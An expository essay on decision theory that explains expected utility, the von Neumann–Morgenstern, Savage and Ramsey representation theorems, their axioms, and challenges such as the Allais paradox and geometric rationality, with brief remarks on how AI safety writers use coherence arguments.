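# Coherent preferences over events and the theorems that link them to expected utility

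## What a decision situation contains

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they should choose, when they are unsure what their choices will lead to. Its standard rule is to maximise expected utility, which means giving each possible result a number for how good it is, weighting that number by how likely the result is, and picking the option with the highest total. Much of the case for this rule rests on a few mathematical results. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), Leonard Savage (1954) and Ethan Bolker (1966) each laid down conditions on an agent's preferences, known as axioms, and proved that any agent who meets them can be described as maximising expected utility. Preferences that satisfy such axioms are called coherent. Richard Jeffrey built Bolker's theorem into a theory of decision.

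Some arguments hold that agents with incoherent preferences are liable to end up with less than they could have had. Writers on AI safety have relied on this claim to predict how advanced artificial agents will behave, and some have cited the mathematical results as if those results established it.

### One choice, three descriptions

A walker is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The example and its numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*. Her menu is the set of options open to her, which are to take the umbrella or leave it. A state is a feature of the world that she does not control and that affects how things turn out. The states here are rain and no rain, and exactly one will occur. An outcome is a result described in as much detail as she cares about.

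| | It rains (probability 0.6) | It does not rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | encumbered, dry (utility 5) | encumbered, dry (utility 5) |
| Leave the umbrella | wet (utility 0) | free, dry (utility 10) |

The probabilities are numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across the states. Most decision theorists read them as the agent's degrees of confidence, though nothing in the mathematics rules out reading them as objective chances. The expected utility of an option is the sum, over the states, of the probability of the state times the utility of the outcome that the option yields there:

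EU(take) = 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

EU(leave) = 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So she should take the umbrella. Her beliefs are as much a part of the decision situation as her options are. If the probability of rain were lowered to 0.2, leaving the umbrella would score 8, even though her two options and her tastes stayed the same.

The utilities must represent the sizes of the gaps between outcomes as well as their order. Suppose that being wet is worth 2, being encumbered and dry 4, and being free and dry 8. The order has not changed, but at a 0.6 chance of rain, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so leaving it is now the better choice. An agent's preferences among sure outcomes do not reveal the sizes of the gaps. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recovered them from preferences among gambles.

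They would have described the walker as choosing between two lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a given probability for each. Taking the umbrella is the lottery that yields "encumbered, dry" for certain, and leaving it yields "wet" with probability 0.6 and "free, dry" with probability 0.4. This description leaves out the weather. If a garden sprinkler soaked her with probability 0.6, and she cared only about whether she got wet, she would face the same lottery. The probabilities are given as part of the options, which is more realistic for a casino than for a walk.

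Savage's theory describes a decision using states, such as rain and no rain, without taking their probabilities as given. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, so "leave the umbrella" assigns "wet" to rain and "free, dry" to no rain. Savage infers the walker's confidence in rain from her preferences, which requires a great many preferences. Two states and three outcomes allow nine acts, and Savage's agent ranks all nine, including one on which she gets wet whatever the weather and one on which she gets wet only if it does not rain.

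Jeffrey did away with the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory, everything the agent has attitudes towards is an event, meaning a set of possible worlds or, equivalently, a proposition. "The walker leaves her umbrella" is the set of all worlds in which she leaves it, including some where it rains and some where she meets a friend on the road. "It rains" is an event too, and she can prefer dry weather to rain in the same sense that she prefers one act to another. Her acts differ from the weather only in that she can make them true. Jeffrey measures how good an event would be by its desirability, which is the average desirability of the ways the event could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true. If the chance of rain is the same whichever option she picks, the desirability of leaving the umbrella is 4, as before.

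The three descriptions agree on the numbers in the table, but they differ in how they handle an umbrella that might fail. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, points out that the umbrella may have holes, or the wind may blow it inside out, so "take the umbrella" and "it rains" do not together determine whether the walker stays dry. A lottery needs only a small change, which is to move some probability from "dry" to "wet". Someone working with Savage's acts has to split the rainy state by wind speed, quality of umbrella and so on, until each act and state together determine one outcome. Bradley doubts that this is always possible, since the world may not be deterministic and the agent may be unable to think of every contingency. Jeffrey's description needs no change, because the event of her taking the umbrella already contains the worlds in which it leaks.

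Bradley also stresses that decision theory does not specify how finely to describe a problem. If the walker leaves out the weather, she ignores something that her choice ought to depend on, but if she includes everything, even the probability of a dust storm on Mars, she will never finish deciding.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

All three theories start from one relation, weak preference. X is weakly preferred to Y when the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. The other notions follow from it:

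- The agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X.
- The agent is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other.
- The agent has a preferential gap if it ranks neither at least as high as the other.

An agent with no strict preference between two options may be indifferent between them or may have a gap in her preferences. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on what these results imply for AI, distinguishes the two by testing whether a slight improvement to one option produces a strict preference. Suppose someone doesn't mind which of two pots she gets, each holding ten dollar bills. If adding an eleventh bill to one pot makes her prefer it, she was indifferent. She may also have no strict preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, but if adding a dollar to the egg still doesn't produce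 one, she has a gap. The axiom called completeness rules out gaps by requiring that, for any two options, the agent either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

Gaps also complicate the step from preferring to choosing. A natural rule is that an agent may choose any option on the menu as long as it does not strictly prefer another option to that one, so she may take the egg or the album. Bradley compares this with a stricter rule, due to the economist Amartya Sen, under which an agent may choose only an option it ranks at least as high as every other on the menu. That rule does not allow her to take either one. Choices that follow the first rule are guaranteed to satisfy the stricter one only when preferences are complete.

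Whether anyone has gaps in their preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Many economists have treated preferences as dispositions to choose, so that an agent prefers whatever it picks. This view, known as revealed preference theory, makes preferences automatically complete, because the agent always ends up picking something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that one option is better or more choiceworthy, and they expect the judgement to explain the choice. Revealed preference still has defenders, at least for the purposes of empirical economics. But Bradley objects, rightly it seems, that if preferring the umbrella is just being disposed to take it, the preference cannot explain or justify taking it. He does not dispute the weaker claim that our knowledge of people's preferences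 ultimately rests on observing their choices.

The walker should take her umbrella if she has the utilities in the table and the chance of rain is 0.6. She should also take it if she has the alternative utilities (2, 4 and 8) and the chance of rain is 0.7, since leaving it then scores only 3.8 against 4. An observer therefore cannot tell from this one choice which beliefs and tastes produced it, but could learn much more from her choices across many menus. Such a record could even reveal a gap in someone's preferences. Suppose a person sometimes picks the egg and sometimes the album, and still does so when the egg comes with a dollar, yet always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg without it. That person is not behaving like someone who is indifferent between the egg and the album. So an observer who relies only on behaviour need not assume that preferences are complete.

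### What a representation theorem proves

Mathematicians use "representation theorem" for any proof that structures of one kind can stand in for structures of another. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) gives the example of two-by-two matrices, which can stand in for the rotations of a plane because multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one rotation after another. In decision theory, numbers stand in for a preference relation. The theorems prove that if an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, then there is a utility function (and, where probabilities are not given, a probability function) such that the agent prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher expected utility. They differ in their axioms, in what X and Y are, and in how precisely the preferences determine the numbers.

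The words "there is" matter here, because the agent need not have calculated anything. Another encyclopedia article, also titled *Decision Theory*, treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of any decision procedure. A walker who follows her grandmother's advice about clouds qualifies if her preferences fit the right pattern.

It also doesn't follow that the numbers record anything in her head. Zynda observed in *Representation theorems and realism about degrees of belief* that whenever preferences fit expected utility with ordinary probabilities, they also fit some other rule with degrees of belief that are not probabilities. For example, suppose the walker believes in rain to degree 0.36 and in no rain to degree 0.16. These add up to 0.52, so they are not probabilities. But if she weights each utility by the square root of her degree of belief, the weights are 0.6 and 0.4,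 and every preference comes out as before. *Realism and representations in decision theory* raises the question of whether this is a rival account of her psychology or the old one in different notation. Her preferences cannot settle that question. Zynda concludes that anyone who wants to treat the probabilities as her real beliefs needs further grounds, such as simplicity, for choosing that description.

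The theorem also leaves open whether she ought to obey the axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility, adapting Zynda, gives the usual argument from these theorems three premises: the axioms are requirements of rationality; anyone who obeys them can be represented as an expected-utility maximiser; and anyone who can be so represented really has the corresponding beliefs and prefers acts with higher expected utility. Only the second premise is mathematical, and proving it gives nobody a reason to accept the axioms. Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, denying that the theorems can either characterise an agent's beliefs and utilities or justify maximising expected utility.

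### The separate claim about loss

One well-known argument for obeying the axioms is that an agent that violates them will make plainly bad choices when it faces several decisions in a row. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents this argument as attractive. In the usual illustrations, a trader takes the agent's money a penny at a time, but the textbook notes that the argument doesn't depend on money. The problem is that the agent follows a dominated strategy, a plan that does worse than another available plan in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

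This is a claim about what happens to agents, and it needs its own argument. Yet people have used "coherence theorem" for results of both sorts. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* allows a loose usage that covers more or less any result connecting rationality axioms with probabilities and expected utility, which makes representation theorems one kind of coherence theorem. *There are no coherence theorems* reserves the name for theorems stating that any agent not representable as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a dominated strategy. The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Bolker and Jeffrey do not meet that standard, since dominated strategies do not appear in any of them. It is disputed whether any other result does.

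Some alignment researchers use "coherence" in another sense, which doesn't require an exploiter. They call a system coherent when its choices at different times, in different circumstances or in different parts of itself are jointly Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other available combination would do better in one respect without doing worse in another. Suppose the walker pays five pounds for a taxi in the morning to avoid a one-in-ten chance of a soaking, then in the evening refuses a two-pound taxi that would have spared her the same chance of an equally unpleasant soaking. Had she done the reverse, she would have run the same risk and kept three pounds. The notion applies even to a bacterium that wastes energy as heat, although nobody can offer a bacterium a trade. Exploitation is then a special case in which someone else gains what the system wastes. In this sense, a single result might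 count as both a representation theorem and a coherence theorem, as Savage's arguably does.

The broad usages cause problems only when someone cites a theorem as evidence about what agents will do. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem entails that if an agent's preferences over lotteries cannot be represented as maximising expected utility, they violate at least one of the axioms. To show that the agent will lose out, one must also show that violating that particular axiom leads it into a dominated strategy. Whether it does can depend on which choices the agent will face, what it knows about them beforehand, and how it plans.

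## Preferences over lotteries

Early in the twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only the order of a person's preferences. If someone chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk, the utilities 3, 2 and 1 fit her choices, but so do 100, 0 and −8. *Preference*, a chapter of Schwarz's course notes on decision theory, explains why this was a problem for expected utility, which also depends on the sizes of the differences between utilities. Frank Ramsey answered the objection in 1926 by looking at choices among gambles, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler version of his answer in 1944.

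We can label the walker's outcomes A (free and dry), B (encumbered and dry) and C (wet). An observer could ask her what chance of A, with C otherwise, would be just as good as B for certain. If her utilities are 10, 5 and 0, the answer is 0.5. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the answer is one third, because 4 is a third of the way from 2 to 8. So the observer can tell from her answer which set fits her.

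This calculation assumes that she ranks gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern instead derived this ranking from axioms. Later writers restated the axioms, and the usual modern list has four.

### The four axioms

The axioms concern mixtures of lotteries. If L and N are lotteries, pL + (1 − p)N is the lottery that runs L with probability p and N otherwise. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives an example with three outcomes. The first lottery yields them with probabilities 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the second with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With p = 0.6, the mixture yields the first outcome with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, and the other two with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2.

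The theory treats this two-stage gamble as identical to a single draw with chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. *Preference* lists this as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries. A gambler who would pay extra for a second draw because he enjoys the suspense violates it.

Write L ≿ M when the agent ranks L at least as high as M, L ≻ M when it strictly prefers L, and L ~ M when it is indifferent. A sure outcome counts as a lottery that yields it with probability 1. The axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

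- Completeness: L ≿ M or M ≿ L. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N.
- Independence: for any p greater than 0 and no greater than 1, L ≿ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking alone.
- Continuity: if L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then there is a p from 0 to 1 such that pL + (1 − p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.

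A charity's director might violate completeness when choosing between a grant that would teach two more people to read and one that would let two more people live to sixty. The director may neither prefer one grant to the other nor consider them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this pair of outcomes to question whether an agent must be able to compare everything.

*Preference* takes an example of intransitive preferences from the philosopher John Broome. A traveller prefers Rome to the mountains because the mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers the mountains to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly not to go. Since his preferences form a cycle, a trader might be able to charge him for a series of swaps that leaves him with the option he started with.

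Someone violates independence if she prefers tea to coffee but prefers a coin toss between coffee and nothing to the same toss between tea and nothing. Preferences can reasonably depend on what else a person will have at the same time. For example, a diner may prefer white wine to red until she learns that she is having steak. But a lottery yields only one of its outcomes. If the coin lands tails, the person choosing between tea and coffee gets nothing whichever she chose, and if it lands heads, she gets her drink. It is hard to see why the possibility of getting nothing should affect which drink she wants.

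The encyclopedia omits the "if and only if" from the independence axiom and states only one direction: if L ≿ M, then the mixtures fall in the same order. This version is too weak for the theorem. An agent who ranks A for certain above every other lottery, and is indifferent among all the rest, satisfies it along with the other three axioms, because mixing often turns his preferences into indifference but never reverses them. Yet no utilities fit his preferences, because he thinks a 99% chance of A is no better than no chance of it. Li closes this gap by splitting the axiom in two, so that mixing preserves both strict preference and indifference.

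Continuity fails for someone who would like an extra ten dollars but would not accept any chance of death to get it. She prefers being ten dollars richer to staying as she is, and staying as she is to dying. By continuity, some mixture of the ten dollars and death must be as good to her as staying as she is. But every mixture with some chance of death is worse, and the only mixture with no chance of death is the ten dollars for certain, which is better.

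The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped, even though a car might kill them on the way. That seems right about ten dollars, but some philosophers still reject continuity where catastrophes are concerned. Bartha and DesRoches defend a theory on which avoiding catastrophe takes strict priority and lesser goods only break ties, as a precise version of the precautionary principle. Stefánsson objects that when the harm comes in degrees, as in public health, such a theory is far too sensitive to trivial differences in how bad things are. An agent who follows Bartha and DesRoches's theory can satisfy the other three axioms, so the theorem needs continuity as well.

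### The proof for finitely many outcomes

Completeness and transitivity let the agent rank a finite list of outcomes. Let b be a best outcome and w a worst one. If the agent is indifferent between b and w, it is indifferent among everything, and giving every outcome the same utility represents its preferences. So suppose b ≻ w, and let R(p) stand for the lottery pb + (1 − p)w. The proof replaces each lottery with an equally good R(p), then compares these replacements by their chance of b.

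1. A higher chance of b is better. Any chance of b at all beats w, because independence takes us from b ≻ w to pb + (1 − p)w ≻ pw + (1 − p)w, and the lottery on the right is just w. Now compare R(0.8) with R(0.6). Since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, R(0.6) is the same as a 0.75 chance of R(0.8) with w otherwise. R(0.8) is trivially a 0.75 chance of R(0.8) with R(0.8) otherwise. The two differ only in the remaining quarter, where one has R(0.8) and the other has w. Since R(0.8) ≻ w, independence gives R(0.8) ≻ R(0.6). The same reasoning works for any p greater than q, with q/p in place of 0.75.

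2. Every outcome matches exactly one of these lotteries. An outcome x lies somewhere between b and w, so by continuity there is a p for which x ~ R(p). There cannot be two, because by step 1 the agent would prefer one of them to the other. Call this p the utility of x, or u(x). Then u(b) = 1 and u(w) = 0.

3. Substitute. Suppose L yields the outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Since x₁ ~ R(u(x₁)), independence allows us to put R(u(x₁)) in the place of x₁ and get a lottery that is exactly as good as L. Do the same for each of the other outcomes, using transitivity to chain the results together. Only b and w are left at the end, and the total chance of b is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). That sum is the expected utility of L, so L ~ R(EU(L)).

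4. Compare. L is as good as R(EU(L)), and M is as good as R(EU(M)). By step 1, then, L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

On this scale, the utility of an outcome is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise.

Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all four axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because any two numbers can be compared and "at least as large as" is transitive. Independence holds because the expected utility of pL + (1 − p)N is p × EU(L) + (1 − p) × EU(N), so mixing the same N into two lotteries with the same p > 0 preserves their order. Continuity holds because any number between two others is a weighted average of them. So if an agent violates any of the axioms, no utility function can represent its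 preferences by expected utility.

Here is the method at work. A second walker finds B exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of A and a 0.3 chance of C, so her utilities are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C. She can take a worn-out umbrella, which gives her an even chance of B and C, or leave it at home, which gives her a 0.4 chance of A and a 0.6 chance of C. To evaluate the umbrella, replace B with the mixture she finds equally good:

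0.5B + 0.5C ~ 0.5(0.7A + 0.3C) + 0.5C = 0.35A + 0.65C

Taking the umbrella is as good as a 0.35 chance of A, and leaving it gives her a 0.40 chance, so she prefers to leave it. Someone who knew her ranking of the three outcomes and her answer to the one question about B could have predicted this without offering her the choice.

### What the utilities measure

The proof assigned 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst, but any other pair of numbers would have done, as long as the best outcome got the larger one. Once those two are fixed, the rest follow. Suppose v is another utility function whose expectations rank the lotteries correctly. The second walker is indifferent between B and 0.7A + 0.3C, so v must give them the same value:

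v(B) = 0.7v(A) + 0.3v(C) = v(C) + 0.7(v(A) − v(C))

The same equation holds for any outcome x, with u(x) in place of 0.7. So v is u multiplied by the positive number v(A) − v(C), plus the constant v(C). Mathematicians call this a positive linear transformation. Every such transformation of u also represents her preferences, because multiplying all expected utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant doesn't change their order.

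Temperature works the same way. On the Celsius scale, 0, 70 and 100 degrees are the same temperatures as 32, 158 and 212 on the Fahrenheit scale, and either set would serve as utilities for C, B and A. Asking whether A is twice as good as something else makes no sense, because the answer would depend on where the zero is. But gaps can be compared, because the step from B up to A is three sevenths of the step from C up to B on both scales and on any other that represents her preferences.

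The scale can also extend beyond its original end points. Suppose the second walker learns that a friend might give her a lift, which she would like even more than A. If she is indifferent between A for certain and an even chance of the lift or C, the lift has a utility of 2, because C has a utility of 0 and half of 2 is the 1 she assigns to A. Her other utilities do not change.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have the same preferences over every lottery even if one thinks the best outcome is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad. The theorem therefore doesn't allow us to compare their utilities or add them up. The utilities also don't separate how much a person likes an outcome from how she feels about risk. The second walker's 0.7 may mean that she hardly minds carrying an umbrella, or that she minds it a lot but dislikes gambling.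 And u is unique only among functions whose expected values put the lotteries in order of preference. Squaring every expected utility on the scale from 0 to 1 would preserve the order too, but the squares would no longer be expected values.

### Allais's two choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices designed to lead people to violate expected utility. His payoffs, in francs, are easiest to follow as prizes on a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random.

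| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Option 2 | nothing | 500 million | 100 million |
| Option 3 | 100 million | 100 million | nothing |
| Option 4 | nothing | 500 million | nothing |

People choose first between options 1 and 2, and then between options 3 and 4. Many take option 1, which makes them rich for certain, and then option 4, which offers a prize five times as large as option 3's with only a slightly smaller chance of winning (10% instead of 11%).

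No utilities fit this pair of preferences. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, 100 million and 500 million. Preferring option 1 to option 2 requires

u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁, and therefore 0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅.

Preferring option 4 to option 3 requires

0.90u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, and therefore 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁.

The two conclusions contradict each other because the preferences violate the independence axiom. On tickets 12 to 100, option 1 yields the same prize as option 2, and option 3 yields the same prize as option 4. Independence requires the agent to ignore those tickets, which makes the choice between options 1 and 2 identical to the choice between options 3 and 4.

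How often people choose this way depends heavily on how the experimenter asks. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the pattern "a fragile empirical finding". In an experiment Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, 58.7% of 75 people showed it and nobody showed the reverse. With large hypothetical dollar prizes, Conlisk found it in 43.6% of 236 people, and the reverse in 6.8%. But when Huck and Müller ran a laboratory version with small sums of real money, only 6 of 74 people (about 8%) violated expected utility in either direction. Blavatskyy and colleagues comment that a theory that accounts for nine people in ten is doing remarkably well.

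How often people show the Allais pattern depends on more than the size of the prizes. The pattern is more common when the middle prize is nearly as large as the top one, as in Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, which used 2,400 and 2,500 Israeli pounds. It is less common when experimenters present the options as two-stage lotteries, perhaps because the shared part is then easier to spot. It can also reverse. In Allais's first choice, moving from option 1 to option 2 takes 11 tickets away from the middle prize, puts 10 of them on the top prize and leaves one with nothing. In several experiments that divided the moved tickets evenly between the top prize and nothing, the opposite violation was more common.

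So some people probably make these choices because probabilities are hard to compare on a page, and they might well correct them if someone pointed out the shared tickets. But others understand the table and still stand by options 1 and 4. They usually argue that drawing ticket 1 after choosing option 2 would be worse than drawing it after choosing option 4, because with option 2 they would have given up a guaranteed fortune. If so, "nothing" is not the same outcome in the two rows, and the conflict with independence disappears once the table records the regret. The worry is that a similar redescription might excuse any violation.

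Lara Buchak's theory allows the same choices without changing the outcomes. An agent may give good prizes less weight than their probability when they are not assured. The value of an option is the utility of its worst prize plus each successive increase in utility, weighted by a function of the chance of getting at least that much. If the function is the square of the chance, and the utilities of the three prizes are 0, 1 and 2, then option 1 scores 1 and option 2 scores slightly less, 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. Option 3 scores 0.11² = 0.0121 and option 4 scores 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.02, so this agent makes the common choices. Buchak also proves a representation theorem, with a weaker axiom in place of Savage's counterpart to independence. Since both theories have a representation theorem, the choice between them depends on the case for independence itself.

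### A couple who would rather toss a coin

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has raised a second challenge to independence, based on fairness. He proposes a weaker standard that he calls geometric rationality. His example is a married couple, treated as a single agent.

Alice wants to move to Atlanta and Bob wants to move to Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston if these were the only options. But Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far better than either city and which Alice likes about as much as Boston. If he gets the offer, they will move there. Otherwise they plan to move to Atlanta, because Bob has already benefited from the 80% chance. They violate independence because they prefer Boston to Atlanta but prefer "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" to "California if possible, otherwise Boston".

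Geometric rationality explains the couple's preference. The couple calculates the expected utility of each plan separately for Alice and for Bob, on scales from 0 to 1, and takes the geometric mean. Since the two people count equally, the couple prefers the plan for which the product of their expected utilities is larger. The numbers below are one possible example.

| | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
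| Atlanta | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.100 |
| Boston | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.120 |
| Even chance of Atlanta or Boston | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.140 |
| 80% California (Alice 0.2, Bob 1), otherwise Boston | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.184 |
| 80% California, otherwise Atlanta | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.218 |

The couple prefers Boston to Atlanta, but the preference reverses once California is mixed in. In the third row, they prefer a coin toss between the two cities to moving to either for certain, because the coin gives both partners a chance. An expected-utility maximiser never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its results, since the expected utility of a mixture lies between the utilities of its parts. If a single utility function has all the probability, there are no competing preferences to treat fairly, and geometric rationality reduces to ordinary expected utility.

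Garrabrant thinks it makes sense for one person to treat her own competing desires in the same way as a couple's. This matters because one could otherwise reply that a couple is not an agent and that multiplying utilities is a procedure for settling disputes. A theorem that John Harsanyi proved in the 1950s gives this reply some support. If each member of a group satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the group does too, and the group is indifferent whenever all of its members are, then its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, which rules out multiplying them. But the theorem assumes that the group obeys independence, so it gives the group no reason to do so.

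A better reply is that the couple cares about something the table leaves out. Moving to Atlanta after Bob had a good chance of California is a different outcome from moving there when he never had a chance of anything. If the couple ranks the first above Boston and the second below it, they do not violate independence, because the two comparisons involve different outcomes. The preference for a coin toss can be explained the same way, since the couple regards "Boston, by a fair toss" as a better outcome than "Boston, because Bob wanted it more".

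Most people would naturally describe what the couple wants this way, and the description preserves the theorem, but it creates a problem. The outcome has to include the chance that Bob had as well as whether the offer came, because no offer comes in a world where the job never existed either, and there the couple prefers Boston. But the theorem requires the agent to rank every lottery over the outcomes, and that now includes the lottery that yields "Boston, by a fair toss" for certain. That lottery is impossible, since a toss that was bound to end in Boston was not fair. Someone who defends independence in this way has to explain what it means for the couple to have preferences about an impossible lottery.

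### Where the probabilities come from

Everything so far assumes that the agent knows the chances. Following the economist Frank Knight, decision theorists call this choice under risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mountaineer who must decide whether to attempt a dangerous summit when the outcome depends on the weather. Even if she has excellent records for the region, she does not face a lottery with known chances, because she still has to judge whether the people who collected the data were careful and whether today resembles the days they recorded.

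The theorem does not cover how she should make that judgement, or even whether her confidence in good weather should obey the rules of probability. She might rank every lottery with stated chances exactly as the axioms require, and still be more confident that the morning will be clear than that the morning or the afternoon will be clear. Her preferences over lotteries would never reveal this mistake, because those lotteries do not involve the weather.

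## Preferences over acts when no probabilities are given

The mountaineer's mistake would show up in her bets on the weather. She would presumably rather bet that the morning will be clear than that the morning or the afternoon will be, although the second bet wins whenever the first does. Ramsey and Savage each showed how to recover a full set of probabilities from preferences between bets.

### Ramsey's method

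The traditional way to measure how strongly someone believes something is to offer her bets and find the lowest odds she will accept. Ramsey thought this basically sound but saw two problems with it, which Gaifman and Liu (2018) explain in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*. An extra pound matters less to someone who stands to win a lot, and some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake. He therefore wanted to measure how much a person values the payoffs before using them to measure her beliefs, and he had to do this without knowing any of her probabilities. Bradley (2004) reconstructs his method in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*.

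1. Find a proposition that the agent believes to degree one half and doesn't care about in itself. Ramsey called such a proposition ethically neutral if its truth or falsity makes nothing else better or worse for her. That a coin will land heads is the usual candidate. Suppose she prefers sun to snow, but is indifferent between "sun if heads, snow if tails" and "snow if heads, sun if tails". If she thought heads more likely than tails she would prefer the first, and if she thought it less likely she would prefer the second. So she believes in heads to degree one half.

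2. Use the coin to measure value. Give the best payoff the value 1 and the worst 0. If a third payoff for certain is exactly as good to her as "best if heads, worst if tails", its value is 0.5. A payoff halfway between that one and the best has a value of 0.75, and so on until the scale is as fine as necessary.

3. Use the values to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between Z for certain and a gamble that yields X if it rains and Y if it doesn't. If p is her degree of belief in rain, then u(Z) = p × u(X) + (1 − p) × u(Y), and therefore

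p = (u(Z) − u(Y)) / (u(X) − u(Y)).

If she values X at 1, Y at 0 and Z at 0.6, she believes in rain to degree 0.6. Ramsey's payoffs are complete courses of the world, so the value of X already includes any feelings she has about the rain.

Every step assumes that she maximises expected utility. Bradley defends Ramsey by arguing that he was trying to use a theory of action to measure belief, not to justify the theory. But the measurement works only if the ratio in step 3 is the same whichever payoffs we use. Ramsey had to adopt this as an axiom, and Gaifman and Liu show by elementary algebra that it is the expected-utility formula in another form.

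The method also fails for agents who seem to have perfectly good degrees of belief. Neth (2023), in *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability*, points out that people with Allais's preferences do not maximise expected utility, yet presumably rely on their probabilities when they choose. Ramsey's method also does not work for an agent who distinguishes only between good and bad outcomes, because there is no outcome halfway between them, even though such an agent could still think rain more likely than snow.

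### Savage's postulates

Savage reversed the order. He measured belief first, which takes only two outcomes that the agent values differently, and then used the probabilities to measure utility. His acts assign an outcome to every state, and he called sets of states events. He imposed these conditions on the agent's preferences among acts:

- Ordering (P1): the preferences are complete and transitive.
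- The sure-thing principle (P2): if two acts have the same outcomes as each other in certain states, the agent can ignore those states when choosing between them. Replacing the shared outcomes with different shared outcomes never changes her preference.
- Separating taste from belief (P3 and P4): by P3, her ranking of outcomes is the same whatever event occurs, except for events she has ruled out. By P4, if she would rather stake one prize on E than on F, she would rather stake any other prize on E too.
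- Richness (P5 and P6): by P5, she is not indifferent among all acts. P6 applies whenever she prefers an act f to an act g. For any outcome x, however good or bad, it must be possible to divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that putting x into either act on any one of them leaves her still preferring f.

The sure-thing principle corresponds to the independence axiom for lotteries, and P6 resembles the continuity axiom. Savage added a seventh postulate for acts with infinitely many possible outcomes.

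His theorem concludes that there are a probability function P and a utility function u such that the agent weakly prefers f to g exactly when

Σ P(s) × u(f(s)) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(g(s)),

where each sum runs over the states s, and f(s) is the outcome of f in s. P is unique, and u is unique up to a positive linear transformation.

### From bets to numbers

Savage defined comparative belief through bets. An agent considers E at least as likely as F if she weakly prefers a bet that wins a prize when E occurs to one that wins the same prize when F occurs. His postulate P4 ensures that this ranking of events does not depend on the prize.

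The sure-thing principle makes these comparisons add up as probabilities should. Suppose a morning may bring rain, snow, fog or none of them, but never two at once, and the walker would rather bet on rain than on snow. Both bets lose if there is fog. By the principle, her preference stays the same if both bets are changed to win in fog, so she would also rather bet on "rain or fog" than on "snow or fog". P3 then helps to rule out the mountaineer's mistake. The mountaineer's two bets differ only if the morning is cloudy and the afternoon clear, and then only the second wins, so she cannot prefer the first.

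An ordering of events by likelihood can fit many assignments of probabilities, or none. If all we know is that the walker thinks rain more likely than no rain, any probability of rain above one half fits. Gaifman and Liu cite a 1959 result in which the events are built from only five states, and the agent's comparisons obey all the rules for comparative probability but match no numerical probabilities.

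P6 solves both problems by making the states divisible into ever less likely events. Suppose someone will toss a coin ten times, and the walker considers all 1,024 sequences equally likely. If she would rather bet on rain than on any 614 of the sequences, but would rather bet on any 615 than on rain, then her probability for rain lies between 614/1,024 and 615/1,024, or roughly 0.5996 and 0.6006. More tosses narrow the range, and in the limit only one number is left.

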